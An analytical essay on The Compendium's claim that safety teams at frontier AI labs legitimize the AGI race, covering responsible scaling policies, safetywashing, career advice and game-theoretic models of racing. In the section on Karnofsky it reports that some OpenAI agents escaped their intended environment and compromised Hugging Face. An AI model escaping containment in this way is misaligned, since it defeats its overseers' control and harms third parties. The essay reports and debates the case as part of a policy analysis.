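# The Compendium's argument that safety teams at frontier AI labs legitimize the AGI race

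## The Compendium and its claim that ideology drives the AGI race

*The Compendium* is a long online document about the risk that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction. Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour, Chris Scammell, Andrea Miotti and Adam Shimi published it in late 2024 for readers with no technical training or prior knowledge of AI. It focuses on artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which it defines as an AI that can do every task a human can do on a computer. Several companies are racing to build one, and *The Compendium* argues that humanity should stop that race.

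When *The Compendium* appeared, Leahy ran Conjecture, an AI company in London, and Alfour worked there too. Miotti works at ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the extinction risk from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a paper by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, including Alfour and Miotti, gives these affiliations. Leahy led Conjecture until 2026 and is now US Director of ControlAI, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*.

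Leahy explained the document at length in *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview of 22 November. He said that the idea was his and he brought in the others, but he probably did not contribute the most. It would therefore be a mistake to treat his remarks there, which are much ruder than the joint summary, as the considered position of all five.

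A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A lab's safety team is the staff whose job is to reduce the dangers of its models. A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a lab's voluntary promise to have certain safeguards in place once its models reach stated levels of danger. The lab can rewrite this policy.

Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them rank AI among the gravest threats to humanity. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao traces the movement's growth to money from tech billionaires, including the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple's main grantmaker was Open Philanthropy, which is now called Coefficient Giving, as Justen notes in *A guide to the AI tribes*.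 Hao also describes how Anthropic embraced a reputation as the principled, safety-first alternative to OpenAI. The Compendium objects that Anthropic's founders, the funders of safety research and many safety researchers come from overlapping circles.

### The case for stopping

The Compendium's argument begins with the claim that AI progress is "bottlenecked by resources, not insights". On this view, a company that buys more chips and data gets a better model without waiting for a scientific discovery. This is slightly oversimplified. One reader pointed out that a copy of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, cost about $43,000 to train that year but only about $250 by late 2024. Cheaper hardware and better methods can explain that drop, but bigger budgets cannot. Still, the argument requires only the weaker claim that no great discovery stands between present methods and AGI, and routine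 improvement of this kind is consistent with that.

On control, Leahy told the Future of Life Institute that engineers grow a modern AI from data rather than writing it line by line, and that they do not understand the program that results. Scaling laws predict how a model's loss (a measure of its prediction error) falls as engineers add data and computing power, but nobody can say what loss a model needs to drive a car. Leahy thinks a science of intelligence that could answer such questions would take generations of mathematicians to build.

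An AI that can do every computer task can do AI research, so it can help build its successor. Leahy estimates that going from AGI to an AI smarter than all of humanity would take six months or less. The joint summary gives no figure, but Leahy and colleagues expect the same sequence, and they expect it to end in human extinction. The machines would reshape the world for their own purposes, out of indifference to people rather than malice, much as people have driven other species extinct. Living safely alongside such systems would take Nobel-level breakthroughs and billions or trillions of dollars, and Leahy and colleagues suspect there is not enough time.

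The argument here relies heavily on the comparison with other species, and several early readers complained that this was no substitute for a detailed argument. One author replied that they had heard this from several people, especially technical readers, and were working on the section. Readers who doubt the extinction step will therefore find little in the first version to change their minds.

The Compendium concludes that humanity must halt the AGI race and build global institutions mature enough to govern the technology. It argues that existing safety and governance work will not be enough, partly because the racing companies have co-opted much of it. It cites ideology to explain why AGI's makers do not stop on their own, even though, by its account, AGI is likely to kill them along with everyone else.

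### Five kinds of builder

In the joint summary, the ideology is "the belief that AI will bring extreme power to whoever builds it first", together with the conviction that building it is the great quest of the age. Amadori and colleagues use the term "dominance doctrine" for a similar belief, that the first actor to create sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming strategic superiority.

People in the race hold the belief for different reasons. According to Leahy, a chapter of the Compendium sorts those trying to build AGI into five groups. He went through the groups for the Future of Life Institute, adding names, and said that they overlap and that the split is not perfect.

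The utopists want to build AGI because they trust themselves to use it well. They believe that if good people build it first, they can give humanity a wonderful future. Leahy places Anthropic in this group, along with many people at OpenAI and effective altruists generally. He names Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist.

Leahy argues that Big Tech companies want more power and see AI as a way to get it, whether or not they believe in utopia. His examples are Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which back OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic respectively.

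The accelerationists think that technology is a moral good in itself and that obstructing it is therefore wrong. Leahy doesn't name any of them, but the investor Marc Andreessen fits the description fairly well. In his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", he described deaths that faster AI development would have prevented as a form of murder.

The zealots think that AI will replace humanity and that this would be good. Leahy considers them few but prominent. His main example is the Google cofounder Larry Page, who Leahy says called Elon Musk a speciesist for not wanting AI to eradicate humans. He also names the AI scientists Richard Sutton and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Leahy's only evidence about Page is this one remark from a quarrel, which is weak support for the claim that Page wants AI to replace humanity.

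The last group in The Compendium is the opportunists, who follow money and power. They were in blockchain before and have no particular loyalty to AGI.

Leahy also says the balance among these groups shifted. In his account, the race was at first among small companies led by utopist founders, but their models became too expensive for them to fund alone. *Timeline of the AGI Movement*, which the Buddhism and AI Initiative published in early 2026, lists the main deals: Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for about $650 million, Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI in January 2023, and Amazon agreed that September to invest between $1 billion and $4 billion in Anthropic. Leahy calls the result a symbiosis in which Big Tech supplies most of the resources and is gradually absorbing the utopists. He expected Microsoft to learn what it needed from OpenAI and then push it aside.

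Leahy wavers on whether a takeover by Big Tech would be good or bad. He first calls Big Tech more dangerous than the utopists because it is more practical. A few minutes later he calls the utopists the biggest problem, because a utopia is so good that it can justify almost anything, whereas a greedy corporation is predictable and so easier to regulate. Timing reconciles the two remarks. If AGI were far off, he would welcome a takeover by Big Tech. If it is close, and the utopists have persuaded Big Tech of this, then in his view the most competent organisations in the world are now working toward the most dangerous goal.

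### The entente dispute

Leahy says that states are the next to be recruited into the AGI race. The entente strategy proposes that a coalition of democracies secure a lead in powerful AI over rivals such as China. Leahy attributes the name to Amodei and to people at RAND, an American policy research organisation, and says that Anthropic, Open Philanthropy and parts of RAND have pushed the idea in Washington. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also used this framing when he wrote in July 2024 that either the United States and its allies or authoritarian states would shape AI, and that "there is no third option".

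One of Leahy's two charges against the strategy is that its proponents are deceiving the American government to get the AGI they already wanted. He gives no example of a lie when he makes this accusation, and Altman and Amodei argued their case in public essays. When the interviewer asks how lab leaders would answer him on China, he also says that most of them have never thought the matter through. If that is true, those leaders are unlikely to be deliberately deceiving the government about it.

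Leahy also rejects proponents' view that the contest with China is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other side does. He argues that if China races to AGI, everyone dies, and if the United States races as well, everyone dies slightly sooner. By this reasoning, the United States gains nothing by racing if China races, and causes the disaster itself if China would have held back. He adds that racing may provoke an attack, and compares it to Ronald Reagan's plan for a missile shield in space, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to strike before the shield was ready.

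How much this proves depends on the odds of losing control. In a simple model, a safe AGI is worth 1 in friendly hands and *v* in the rival's, and a loss of control is worth 0. If the rival races alone, it loses control with probability *p*, so holding back is worth (1 − *p*)*v*. If both race, the hurry raises the probability to *q*, and with even chances of winning, racing is worth (1 − *q*)(1 + *v*)/2. Leahy sets *p* and *q* at 1, which makes both options worth 0. With *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.6 and *v* = 0.2, holding back is worth 0.10 and racing 0.24, so a government with those beliefs would race. If *v* is 0.9 instead, so that a Chinese victory looks only slightly worse than an American one, holding back is worth 0.45 and racing 0.38.

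The numbers are invented, but they show where the disagreement lies. Leahy's argument is sound for someone who already accepts that AGI built in a hurry will almost certainly escape control. It will not persuade someone who puts the chance at one in two and fears the Chinese government. Leahy would reply that both options are bad and that the proponents have assumed that a third, an agreement to stop, is unavailable. He seems to be right about that, because Altman asserts that no such option exists but does not argue for it.

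### Ideology or profit

There is a simpler explanation for all of this. Perhaps the labs are ordinary companies that want to make money.

Several writers critical of the labs argue, or come close to arguing, that profit drives the AGI race. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which defines AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk*, describes a compliant AGI as the worker capitalists dream of, with no wages and no union. Anthony Aguirre, in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, grants that many researchers began as idealists but says they are no longer in charge. He says the giant companies now in charge expect productivity for society and profits for themselves, and that a general AI lets them enter every sector at once.

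Leahy replies that the race made no sense in purely economic terms until recently. He concedes that it now does, given the current hype, so the question of what drives the race has to be considered separately for each period.

The ideological explanation is the better one for the early years. DeepMind's founders set out in 2010 to build general-purpose AI, long before anyone had a product to sell, and one of them, Shane Legg, had taken part in a 1990s mailing list about the coming "singularity". Critics whose politics are quite different from the Compendium's give much the same account of the race's origins. Torres, in *TESCREAL*, summarises work with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru that traces the race to a utopian movement of the early 1990s. The research institute DAIR, in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, presents that work as its answer to why anyone tries to build AGI. But Gebru and Torres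 tend to regard AGI as largely a fantasy that serves capitalist ends, according to *Timeline of the AGI Movement*, which draws on both their work and the Compendium.

Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, it has been much harder to tell whether ideology or profit drives the race, because a believer and a profit maximizer would both raise billions, buy chips and ship products. Cases where belief and revenue favor different choices would help distinguish them, but these are rare. One is Sutskever's company Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion in 2024 to train superhuman AI with no commercial goal, though its investors may have had returns in mind. The most defensible version of the premise is that ideology started the race and still guides some of the people who lead it, while money accounts for most of its current size. The Compendium makes a stronger claim, but this version is close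 to Leahy's own account of Big Tech and the utopists.

Whether labs are driven by profit or belief affects whether it is worth trying to persuade their leaders. If the labs maximize profit, it mostly isn't worth it, because a chief executive who lost faith in AGI would still have investors to satisfy. Laws and liability would be more useful. If founders act from belief, changing their minds could matter a great deal, but a critic would have to change the right belief. Amodei already warns in public that AI could be catastrophic, so telling him again achieves nothing. The critic would have to weaken his confidence that careful people should build it first.

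Leahy argues that anyone who cared enough about the risk to refuse to build AGI would have left the labs, so the opinions of those who remain carry no more weight than an oil executive's views on climate change. This is an argument from selection, and it would apply equally if nobody in the labs had any ideology. But he sees one honourable course for the labs' leaders. Amodei could go to the president, say that he is in a race he cannot stop alone, and ask for a halt that binds everyone. A sincere believer is more likely to make that request than a company that cares only about profit. So if The Compendium is right about ideology, there is more reason to keep talking to the leaders of labs like Anthropic than Leahy allows.

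### The authors' own interests

Leahy says his independence lets him make criticisms that others cannot. "My money doesn't really depend on anyone," he told the Future of Life Institute, and he contrasted himself with people whose conflicts of interest keep them quiet.

The obvious objection is that Leahy was then running an AI company, Conjecture. Longterm Wiki's *Connor Leahy* describes it as a for-profit business, and it had investors. Leahy had also helped found EleutherAI, a research group that released its own large language models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. He now works for ControlAI, which exists to warn about superintelligence, so his interest is now professional rather than commercial.

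None of this refutes the Compendium. Leahy does seem independent in the way that matters most for his purposes, since he can attack Anthropic and Open Philanthropy without fear for his salary, which many safety researchers can't do. But he discounts what lab employees say on the ground that people with certain opinions end up in those jobs, and the same reasoning applies to the head of a small AI company with a rival approach, or to a professional campaigner. Anyone can check the arguments about scaling and control, but not his account of what lab leaders privately want, so his own position matters most when judging that account.

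## How lab safety work is said to legitimize the race, and what the authors advise

Leahy and colleagues argue that existing safety work is inadequate and that the racing companies have co-opted much of it. Only co-option would make safety work inside a lab harmful, because research that is merely inadequate just wastes the researcher's career.

The legitimation effect is the extra trust, talent or freedom from regulation that a lab gains because people see it doing safety work. It could arise in several ways, some much better supported by evidence than others.

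### Reassurance

When a lab's safety team publishes good research, outsiders who cannot judge how dangerous the lab's models are take it as a sign that the lab is careful. Engineers who would refuse to work for a reckless company then apply for jobs there, customers buy its products, and legislators feel less need to step in. As a result, the lab builds more powerful models sooner than it could have with a worse reputation.

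The joint summary does not spell out these steps. Remmelt (2024), a critic who did not write the Compendium, gives a fuller version in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Remmelt separates actual safety, which depends on what a system does to people and the world, from perceived safety, which depends on what people believe about it. Labs need perceived safety because they rely on outsiders for money and permission. By his figures, DeepMind lost $649 million in 2019, and it could not have kept losing that much without Google covering the losses. Outsiders who thought a lab was dangerous could stop it, so research that calms them without reducing the danger weakens the restraint that Remmelt thinks would work best. This is safetywashing, presenting a company or its work as safer than it is, though the researchers involved may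 be sincere.

The Compendium also argues that safety research improves the product. It says companies can use interpretability, the study of how models work inside, to race faster. It also says that scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising models on tasks that people struggle to check, helps Anthropic build chatbots and earn revenue. One early reader replied that it was unclear how interpretability would speed up the race. That is fair, but the point about revenue is stronger, because safety researchers helped develop the technique of training models on human ratings, which made ChatGPT usable. Still, a lab would get this benefit even if nobody outside had heard of its safety team, so it is a separate harm from legitimation.

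### Delay

Leahy thinks the labs also use safety work to delay binding laws. He told the Future of Life Institute that they are copying the tobacco, asbestos and oil industries. A company that benefits from the status quo asks for more study instead of answering its critics. In his parody, a cigarette maker says that the evidence on lung cancer is not all in, so the government should start with more evaluations and perhaps a committee. In AI, evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how dangerous it is. Safety teams run many of them, and the lab keeps building while the testing goes on.

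The tobacco history is about right. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, says that cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to ask for more evidence instead of fighting the findings directly. But Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies are doing something radically different, because they flood public debate with potential future risks. Cigarette makers did not warn the public that smoking could be catastrophic. The tobacco analogy works for calls for more research, but it works badly for the denial of harm.

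Leahy does offer one example of something like denial. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. At a hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted the line to him and suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs. According to Leahy, Altman said that this was exactly what he meant. In fact Altman gave his views on jobs and didn't correct the senator, which was evasive but did not amount to agreement.

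### The dispute over responsible scaling policies

A lab can point to its responsible scaling policy (RSP) when somebody proposes a law, so RSPs are the natural test of the delay argument. The Compendium complains that these policies include no roadmap for government enforcement and that companies can amend them as they see fit. It calls the approach reactive and says it reverses the burden of proof, since companies in most dangerous industries must put safeguards in place before any harm occurs. It also doubts that a frightening incident would produce agreement to stop, because people have long explained away each advance in AI once it arrives.

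Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, defended responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in an October 2023 post called "RSPs are pauses done right". A pause, unlike a permanent stop, needs a condition for resuming, and Hubinger proposed writing that condition into an RSP. The lab would test its models as it scaled up, and if they reached a dangerous level before the safeguards were ready, it would stop until the safeguards were in place. He thought labs would accept this more readily than an immediate halt, and he wanted governments to make it law.

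Paul Christiano defended responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in the same month. He was then running the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that had helped develop them. He granted that a durable, enforced global pause would reduce risk more than even very good RSPs, but he expected such a pause to be politically difficult and did not want it to be the only option. He thought voluntary policies made effective regulation more likely, partly because they gave outsiders something specific to criticise.

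One reader of the Compendium argued that RSPs are not reactive at all, since a lab defines each danger level before any model reaches it. This is right about how the policies are designed, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the company writes its own tests, judges the results and can change the thresholds.

Christiano also said that he would have significant reservations if he thought RSPs made regulation harder. He and Leahy therefore accept the same test but disagree about whether a voluntary policy makes binding law easier or harder to pass. Neither had much evidence at the time. Both defenders of RSPs also had a stake in the answer, since Hubinger worked for a lab with an RSP and Christiano was promoting an idea he had helped to shape. Christiano has since joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, in September 2026, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*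 (2026).

### Funders and career advisers

Leahy complains that effective altruists in Washington often tell policymakers that AI could kill everybody, but say no when asked whether to ban it. He told the Future of Life Institute that policymakers find this very confusing. His explanation is that an alliance around Anthropic and Open Philanthropy claims to speak for AI safety while some of its members want to build AGI themselves.

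The message is confusing but not necessarily dishonest, since someone can think that AGI is extremely dangerous and also that a ban would fail or leave the field to worse actors. The financial ties are harder to explain away. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was among Anthropic's first investors. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic, and Wiblin reports his view that the company is successfully walking the "thin line" between racing to win and prioritising safety. Oliver Habryka, who ran offices for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, raised a worry similar to Leahy's. In a passage that Remmelt quotes, he wrote that without trust in Anthropic's leaders, its supporters were only adding another player to an arms race.

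The movement also supplies the labs with staff. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social impact, runs a job board that has listed positions at the frontier labs. Remmelt wrote to its staff in May 2023 to object. The board described its jobs as "handpicked to help you tackle the world's most pressing problems", yet they included IT support and general software engineering at companies building AGI. Visitors could click through to an application without seeing any warning about the employer. Another critic, commenting on the LessWrong copy of Remmelt's post, asked about a halo effect, in which a lab gains some of the good name of an organisation that recommends it.

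Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours replied that a lab job can be the best career step for some readers, even outside safety. His colleague Conor Barnes said the organisation had added links to its article on working at AI labs in June 2023, accidentally dropped them, and now restored them. He also removed a prompt engineering job that fell below the board's standard. The article urges "an enormous amount of care" before joining an organisation that might do great harm.

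This is a reasonable reply for safety jobs, if one thinks the research does more good than harm. It is much less convincing for IT support, because a person in that job gives the lab labour and whatever reputation comes with the listing but does no safety research. The defence then depends on the skills and connections the person gains and on what they later do with them, which 80,000 Hours can't control.

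### The selection argument

Leahy compares lab staff to oil executives, whose jobs select for their opinions. If he is right, that would explain why so few lab staff call for a halt. It would also make their testimony weak evidence, though it wouldn't show that they are wrong.

For example, suppose an outsider thinks lab safety work is equally likely to help or harm. Suppose also that 95% of lab researchers would say it helps if it did, and 90% would say so even if it did not. After hearing one of them say it helps, the outsider should raise their estimate that it does from 50% to about 51%. The testimony is nearly worthless as evidence, but it very slightly supports the researcher's view. To show that the researcher is mistaken, Leahy needs a separate argument about what the work does.

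By the same reasoning, insiders' statements carry a lot of weight when they go against their employer's interest. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction. Others had left labs with similar warnings, but this time key people still at the company endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Hubinger, who now leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company has no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems, according to Fortune (2026).

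An oil executive who said this about the climate would be worth listening to. Hubinger's statement also shows that lab jobs select for people who are willing to stay, including some who don't think the danger is small. So outsiders should take insiders seriously when they describe the danger, but heavily discount their claims that their own jobs reduce it. Selection also affects those who leave, since almost anyone who resigns in protest will say that staying was a mistake.

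### When safety work does net harm

Lab safety work does net harm if legitimizing the race adds more risk than the research removes. Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe if governments pass no binding law in time, and *b* the lower chance if they do. Without lab safety teams, the chance of such a law is *m*. With them, it falls to *n*, but their research removes a fraction *r* of the remaining risk. The teams do net harm when the risk with them, (1 − *r*)(*a* − *n*(*a* − *b*)), is greater than the risk without them, *a* − *m*(*a* − *b*).

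As an example with invented numbers, suppose the risk is 20% without a law (*a*) and 5% with one (*b*), and the chance of a law without safety teams is 30%. The overall risk is then 15.5%. If the teams reassure legislators enough to cut the chance of a law to 25%, the risk rises to 16.25%. If their research then removes a tenth of that risk, it falls to about 14.6%, and the teams have done net good. But if they cut the chance of a law to 15%, the same research leaves the risk at about 16.0%, higher than without the teams. With research this effective, the teams do net harm if the chance of a law falls below about 18.5%. They can also do net harm if their research is poor. If the chance of a law is 25% and the research removes only 4% of the risk, the total is 15.6%, slightly higher than with no teams.

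Nobody has good estimates of these quantities, and people on each side mostly guess them based on their general outlook. Remmelt puts *r* close to zero because he thinks no method can keep an open-ended, general-purpose system under control while companies scale it up this fast. If he is right, even a small legitimation effect makes the work harmful.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, questioned Remmelt's argument in the comments. He said it seemed to imply that labs should spend less on safety, and he wanted stronger reasons before accepting that. He thought imperfect control might last long enough to get important work out of AI systems. He also suggested that good monitoring of dangerous capabilities could alarm outsiders in time. Remmelt answered that a team devoted to such monitoring is great marketing because it implies the product is extraordinarily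 powerful.

Cotton-Barratt's best objection was that regulators and investors can hardly tell an excellent safety team from a mediocre one. If so, a lab gets most of the reputational benefit from having a team at all, and one more good researcher adds to the research while barely changing the lab's reputation. Even if safety teams as a whole do more harm than good, it could then still be worthwhile for another researcher to join one. Remmelt called this "a fair argument" and said he would think about it.

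He answered this in the comments on the LessWrong copy, where he argued that treating the choice as an individual one is too limiting. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations all stopped recommending lab jobs and explained why, he said, a whole community would learn that the labs had not kept their side of the bargain. This is a good reply, but it changes the advice. A public refusal by many people might damage a lab's reputation, while one researcher who quietly turns down an offer gives up the research and barely affects how the lab looks.

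### What the authors advise

Leahy and colleagues write that humanity must "oppose this ideology and the race to AGI" and ask readers for help, but the joint summary contains no instruction to stay out of the labs. That career advice is an inference from the quoted sentence, Leahy's selection argument, and his remark to the Future of Life Institute that no private corporation should be building AGI in the foreseeable future.

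Leahy also used the phrase "drive a wedge" in that interview to describe one of his reasons for writing the Compendium. He said that some people in AI safety want to stop AGI, while others think it is acceptable as long as they control it, and that the two groups mistake each other for allies and cannot coordinate until they notice the disagreement. He wants each side to state its position and debate the other, and he acknowledges that they may settle the disagreement peacefully.

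Some of his language is much harsher. He says that anyone who feels they must race to AGI is "the bad guy". But towards the end of the interview he recommends patient explanation. He says many powerful people have never heard the arguments because nobody has sat down and politely explained them. He describes an acquaintance who got three meetings by emailing politicians a weekly summary of AI news, and he would like two people in every American state to do the same. He tells listeners not to make the cause their identity, since they would probably burn out, and suggests spending an hour or two a week on it.

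This advice is sensible for a member of the public but offers little to a safety researcher with a job offer from Anthropic. One early reader of the Compendium made roughly this complaint, asking whether to quit a prestigious safety job to tweet and talk to friends. One author replied that they had cut a section on how such small actions add up, and that the next version should suggest bigger projects for people who already know the field. The same author, speaking only for themselves, called government work on AI good and necessary, with some caveats.

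Another reader objected to the tone of the prologue, which says that evil triumphs if good people do nothing. The reader worried that this would seem to accuse AI developers of causing harm on purpose, and that people would stop reading. Leahy and colleagues answered that the adversarial tone was "an explicit choice", that the rest of the document contrasted with it, and that they were waiting to see whether it put people off. The objection has some force, because Leahy and colleagues hope to separate worried lab employees from their employers. They need those employees, most of whom do not think of themselves as evil, to keep reading.

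Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has since given lab employees this advice directly. In October 2026 he published an open letter to the researchers he trained and those who built on his work, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He opens by admitting that for years he played down his colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe that his life's work could not do harm. This point about motivated reasoning resembles the selection argument more than the legitimation premise. A researcher can accept it, and leave, without believing that safety teams make the labs look better than they are.

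In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) gives another reason for leaving a lab, one that doesn't depend on the claim that safety teams legitimize the race. He argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He was leaving for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems.

Bengio also doesn't fit neatly on either side of Leahy's wedge. He wants people out of the companies, but he has his own proposal for building a safe superintelligence, called Scientist AI. His organisation, LawZero, is also hiring, and the notes to the podcast interview *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026) direct applicants to its vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board.

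## Why safety researchers in and around the labs disagree

Many researchers who think AI could cause human extinction still work at frontier labs or encourage others to. Their main reason is the replacement argument, the claim that if a careful person or company withdraws, a less careful one takes its place.

Most of these researchers were responding to something other than the Compendium. Holden Karnofsky was answering people who think working at an AI company is inherently unethical, and Evan Hubinger was responding to a colleague's resignation. Akash, a LessWrong writer who would like more lab staff to move into government, commented on the Compendium itself.

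### Karnofsky and the replacement argument

Karnofsky has an unusually large personal interest in the question. He works at Anthropic and is married to its president and cofounder, so he has a big financial stake in its success. He brought up his marriage himself when he spoke to Wiblin in July 2025 and said people would rightly not see him as neutral wherever he worked. He doesn't think everyone who wants to work on AI safety should join Anthropic.

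Karnofsky says that too many of the players in the race don't believe in the risks, or don't care about them. If Anthropic announced a slowdown, he expects these players would say "This is awesome!", because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting. He thinks critics of lab work wrongly assume that every company would like to go slowly and speeds up only to keep pace with the others. If that were so, racing would be like littering, and careful people should refuse to do it.

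He also expects that if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only a little, since the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome the delay, but he thinks the overall effect would be bad.

Leahy accepts the premise of the replacement argument. He told the Future of Life Institute that companies that refuse to race drop out, and then "whoever the least cares about this enters the race". But he sees this as how the disaster happens, not as a reason to take part. He thinks a lab leader who believes it should try to stop everyone at once, by founding a political party, winning over unions and starting international talks.

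A company could in principle race and campaign for binding rules at the same time. Karnofsky agrees that the risk cannot become really low unless government policy plays an important part. But a company in the race has reasons to resist particular rules. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the New York legislator Alex Bores accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

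Karnofsky's picture of his rivals also looks less accurate than it did in 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making an AI's aims match what people intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development the month before, after some of its AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised another company, Hugging Face. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Pachocki seems to want a slower race, and Bessent at least gives China's behaviour as his reason for racing. Both remarks fit the coordination problem that Karnofsky said didn't exist, though Bessent might refuse to pause even if China agreed to.

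### What a frontier company can do for safety

Karnofsky thinks a company at the frontier can reduce risk in three ways. It can develop safety measures that are cheap enough for competitors to adopt. It can win recruits and other benefits by being responsible, so that its rivals have to compete on responsibility too. And it can tell the world how powerful models behave in tests and in ordinary use, which is useful even if no competitor changes anything.

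Karnofsky compares the cheap measures to cage-free egg pledges. Open Philanthropy, which he used to run, funded advocates who asked grocers and fast-food companies to pledge to sell only cage-free eggs. Ten protesters might be enough to persuade a company, since the pledge was cheap and the protests brought bad publicity. Karnofsky estimates that companies have kept about half of these pledges, maybe more, and he considers the programme Open Philanthropy's most successful. He says people who take this approach have to be comfortable with making the situation better without making it good.

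Karnofsky's comparison partly undermines his own case, because the protesters won those pledges from outside the egg companies. He can reply that somebody has to work out which measures are cheap and effective, and that a frontier lab is a good place to do it. But the Compendium argues that living safely alongside superintelligence requires breakthroughs worthy of a Nobel Prize. If that is right, a cheap safeguard might be widely adopted and still fail against superintelligence. Karnofsky doesn't need the safeguard to work forever, though. He hopes to make an AI takeover very hard while the systems are at roughly human level, so that people can get useful work out of them during that period.

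Competition on responsibility has a different problem because it relies on the legitimation effect. Rivals feel pressure only if a company attracts talent by looking safe, which is what the Compendium's side objects to. Those rivals may respond with better safety work, which does good, or with better publicity, which does harm, and outsiders often can't tell which has happened.

A company that informs the public about its models is harder to object to, but it decides how much outsiders see. According to Gaydio, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had refused to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its newest model before launch.

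One critic on LessWrong has also questioned whether Anthropic needs to be at the frontier. He suggested that it could stay slightly behind, and that a model that was 25% worse might be nearly as profitable. That would preserve most of the opportunities for safety research while putting less pressure on competitors, although rivals might be less inclined to copy a company that was losing to them.

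### The race as a game

Leahy and Karnofsky both deny that the AGI race is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both sides defect although both would prefer that neither did.

Joe Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic in 2025 and speaks only for himself, suggests numbers for the chance of extinction in a 2026 essay on restraining AI development. The chance is 50% if you build superintelligence and your rival does not, 60% if your rival builds it first, and 10% if neither of you rushes.

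We can turn these odds into payoffs by counting extinction as 0, a world you shape as 1, and a world your rival shapes as 0.5. If you both hold back, the resulting world is a mixture worth 0.75 and survives nine times in ten, so the payoff is 0.68. If you both rush, we assume each of you has an even chance of winning. The table gives your payoff under Carlsmith's odds and under two more extreme beliefs.

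| What happens | Rushing is very risky | Rushing is always fatal | Rushing is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Only you rush | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Only your rival rushes | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Both rush | 0.35 | 0 | 0.75 |

With Carlsmith's odds in the "very risky" column, your best choice is to do whatever your rival does. Holding back beats rushing by 0.68 to 0.50 if your rival holds back, but rushing wins by 0.35 to 0.20 if your rival rushes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the other to leave. It is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma, because neither side wants to break a mutual pause. But each has to believe that the other will keep it, and Carlsmith warns that expecting the worst can bring it about. The result also depends on how bad you think a world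 shaped by your rival would be. If that world is worth less than about 0.11 to you, rushing alone beats a mutual pause, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

Leahy believes that rushing is always fatal, and in that column you never have a reason to rush.

The rivals Karnofsky describes believe, or act as if they believe, that rushing is safe. They do better by rushing whatever anyone else does. A mutual pause is worth no more to them than a race, so they would not sign an agreement to slow down. Carlsmith makes the same point about players who don't think the risk is real. A careful company facing such a rival can only choose between 0.20 and 0.35, so it should race.

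The dispute therefore depends on beliefs about how likely AGI built in a hurry is to escape control, and about whether rivals would pause if one company did. If escape is almost certain, rivals' motives don't matter, because a careful company gains nothing by beating them. Karnofsky is much more optimistic, and puts the odds of things going well at about 50%, even if humanity remains reckless. At odds like these, rivals' motives matter a great deal, because a pause is attractive if they would pause too, and otherwise racing is attractive until a law binds them.

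The table leaves out the harm an extra competitor does by making everyone hurry. With Carlsmith's odds, that harm would have to cut the payoff from racing by more than 40%, from 0.35 to below 0.20, before a careful player should stay out. That may be plausible for two hostile countries, but it probably matters less which of two American companies shapes the world. If a world shaped by the rival is worth 0.9, staying out is worth 0.36 and racing 0.43, so a cut of about a sixth is enough to make staying out the better choice. The replacement argument is therefore weaker for Anthropic against OpenAI than for the United States against China, unless Anthropic's AI would be much safer than its rival's.

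### Carlsmith's case for restraint and research

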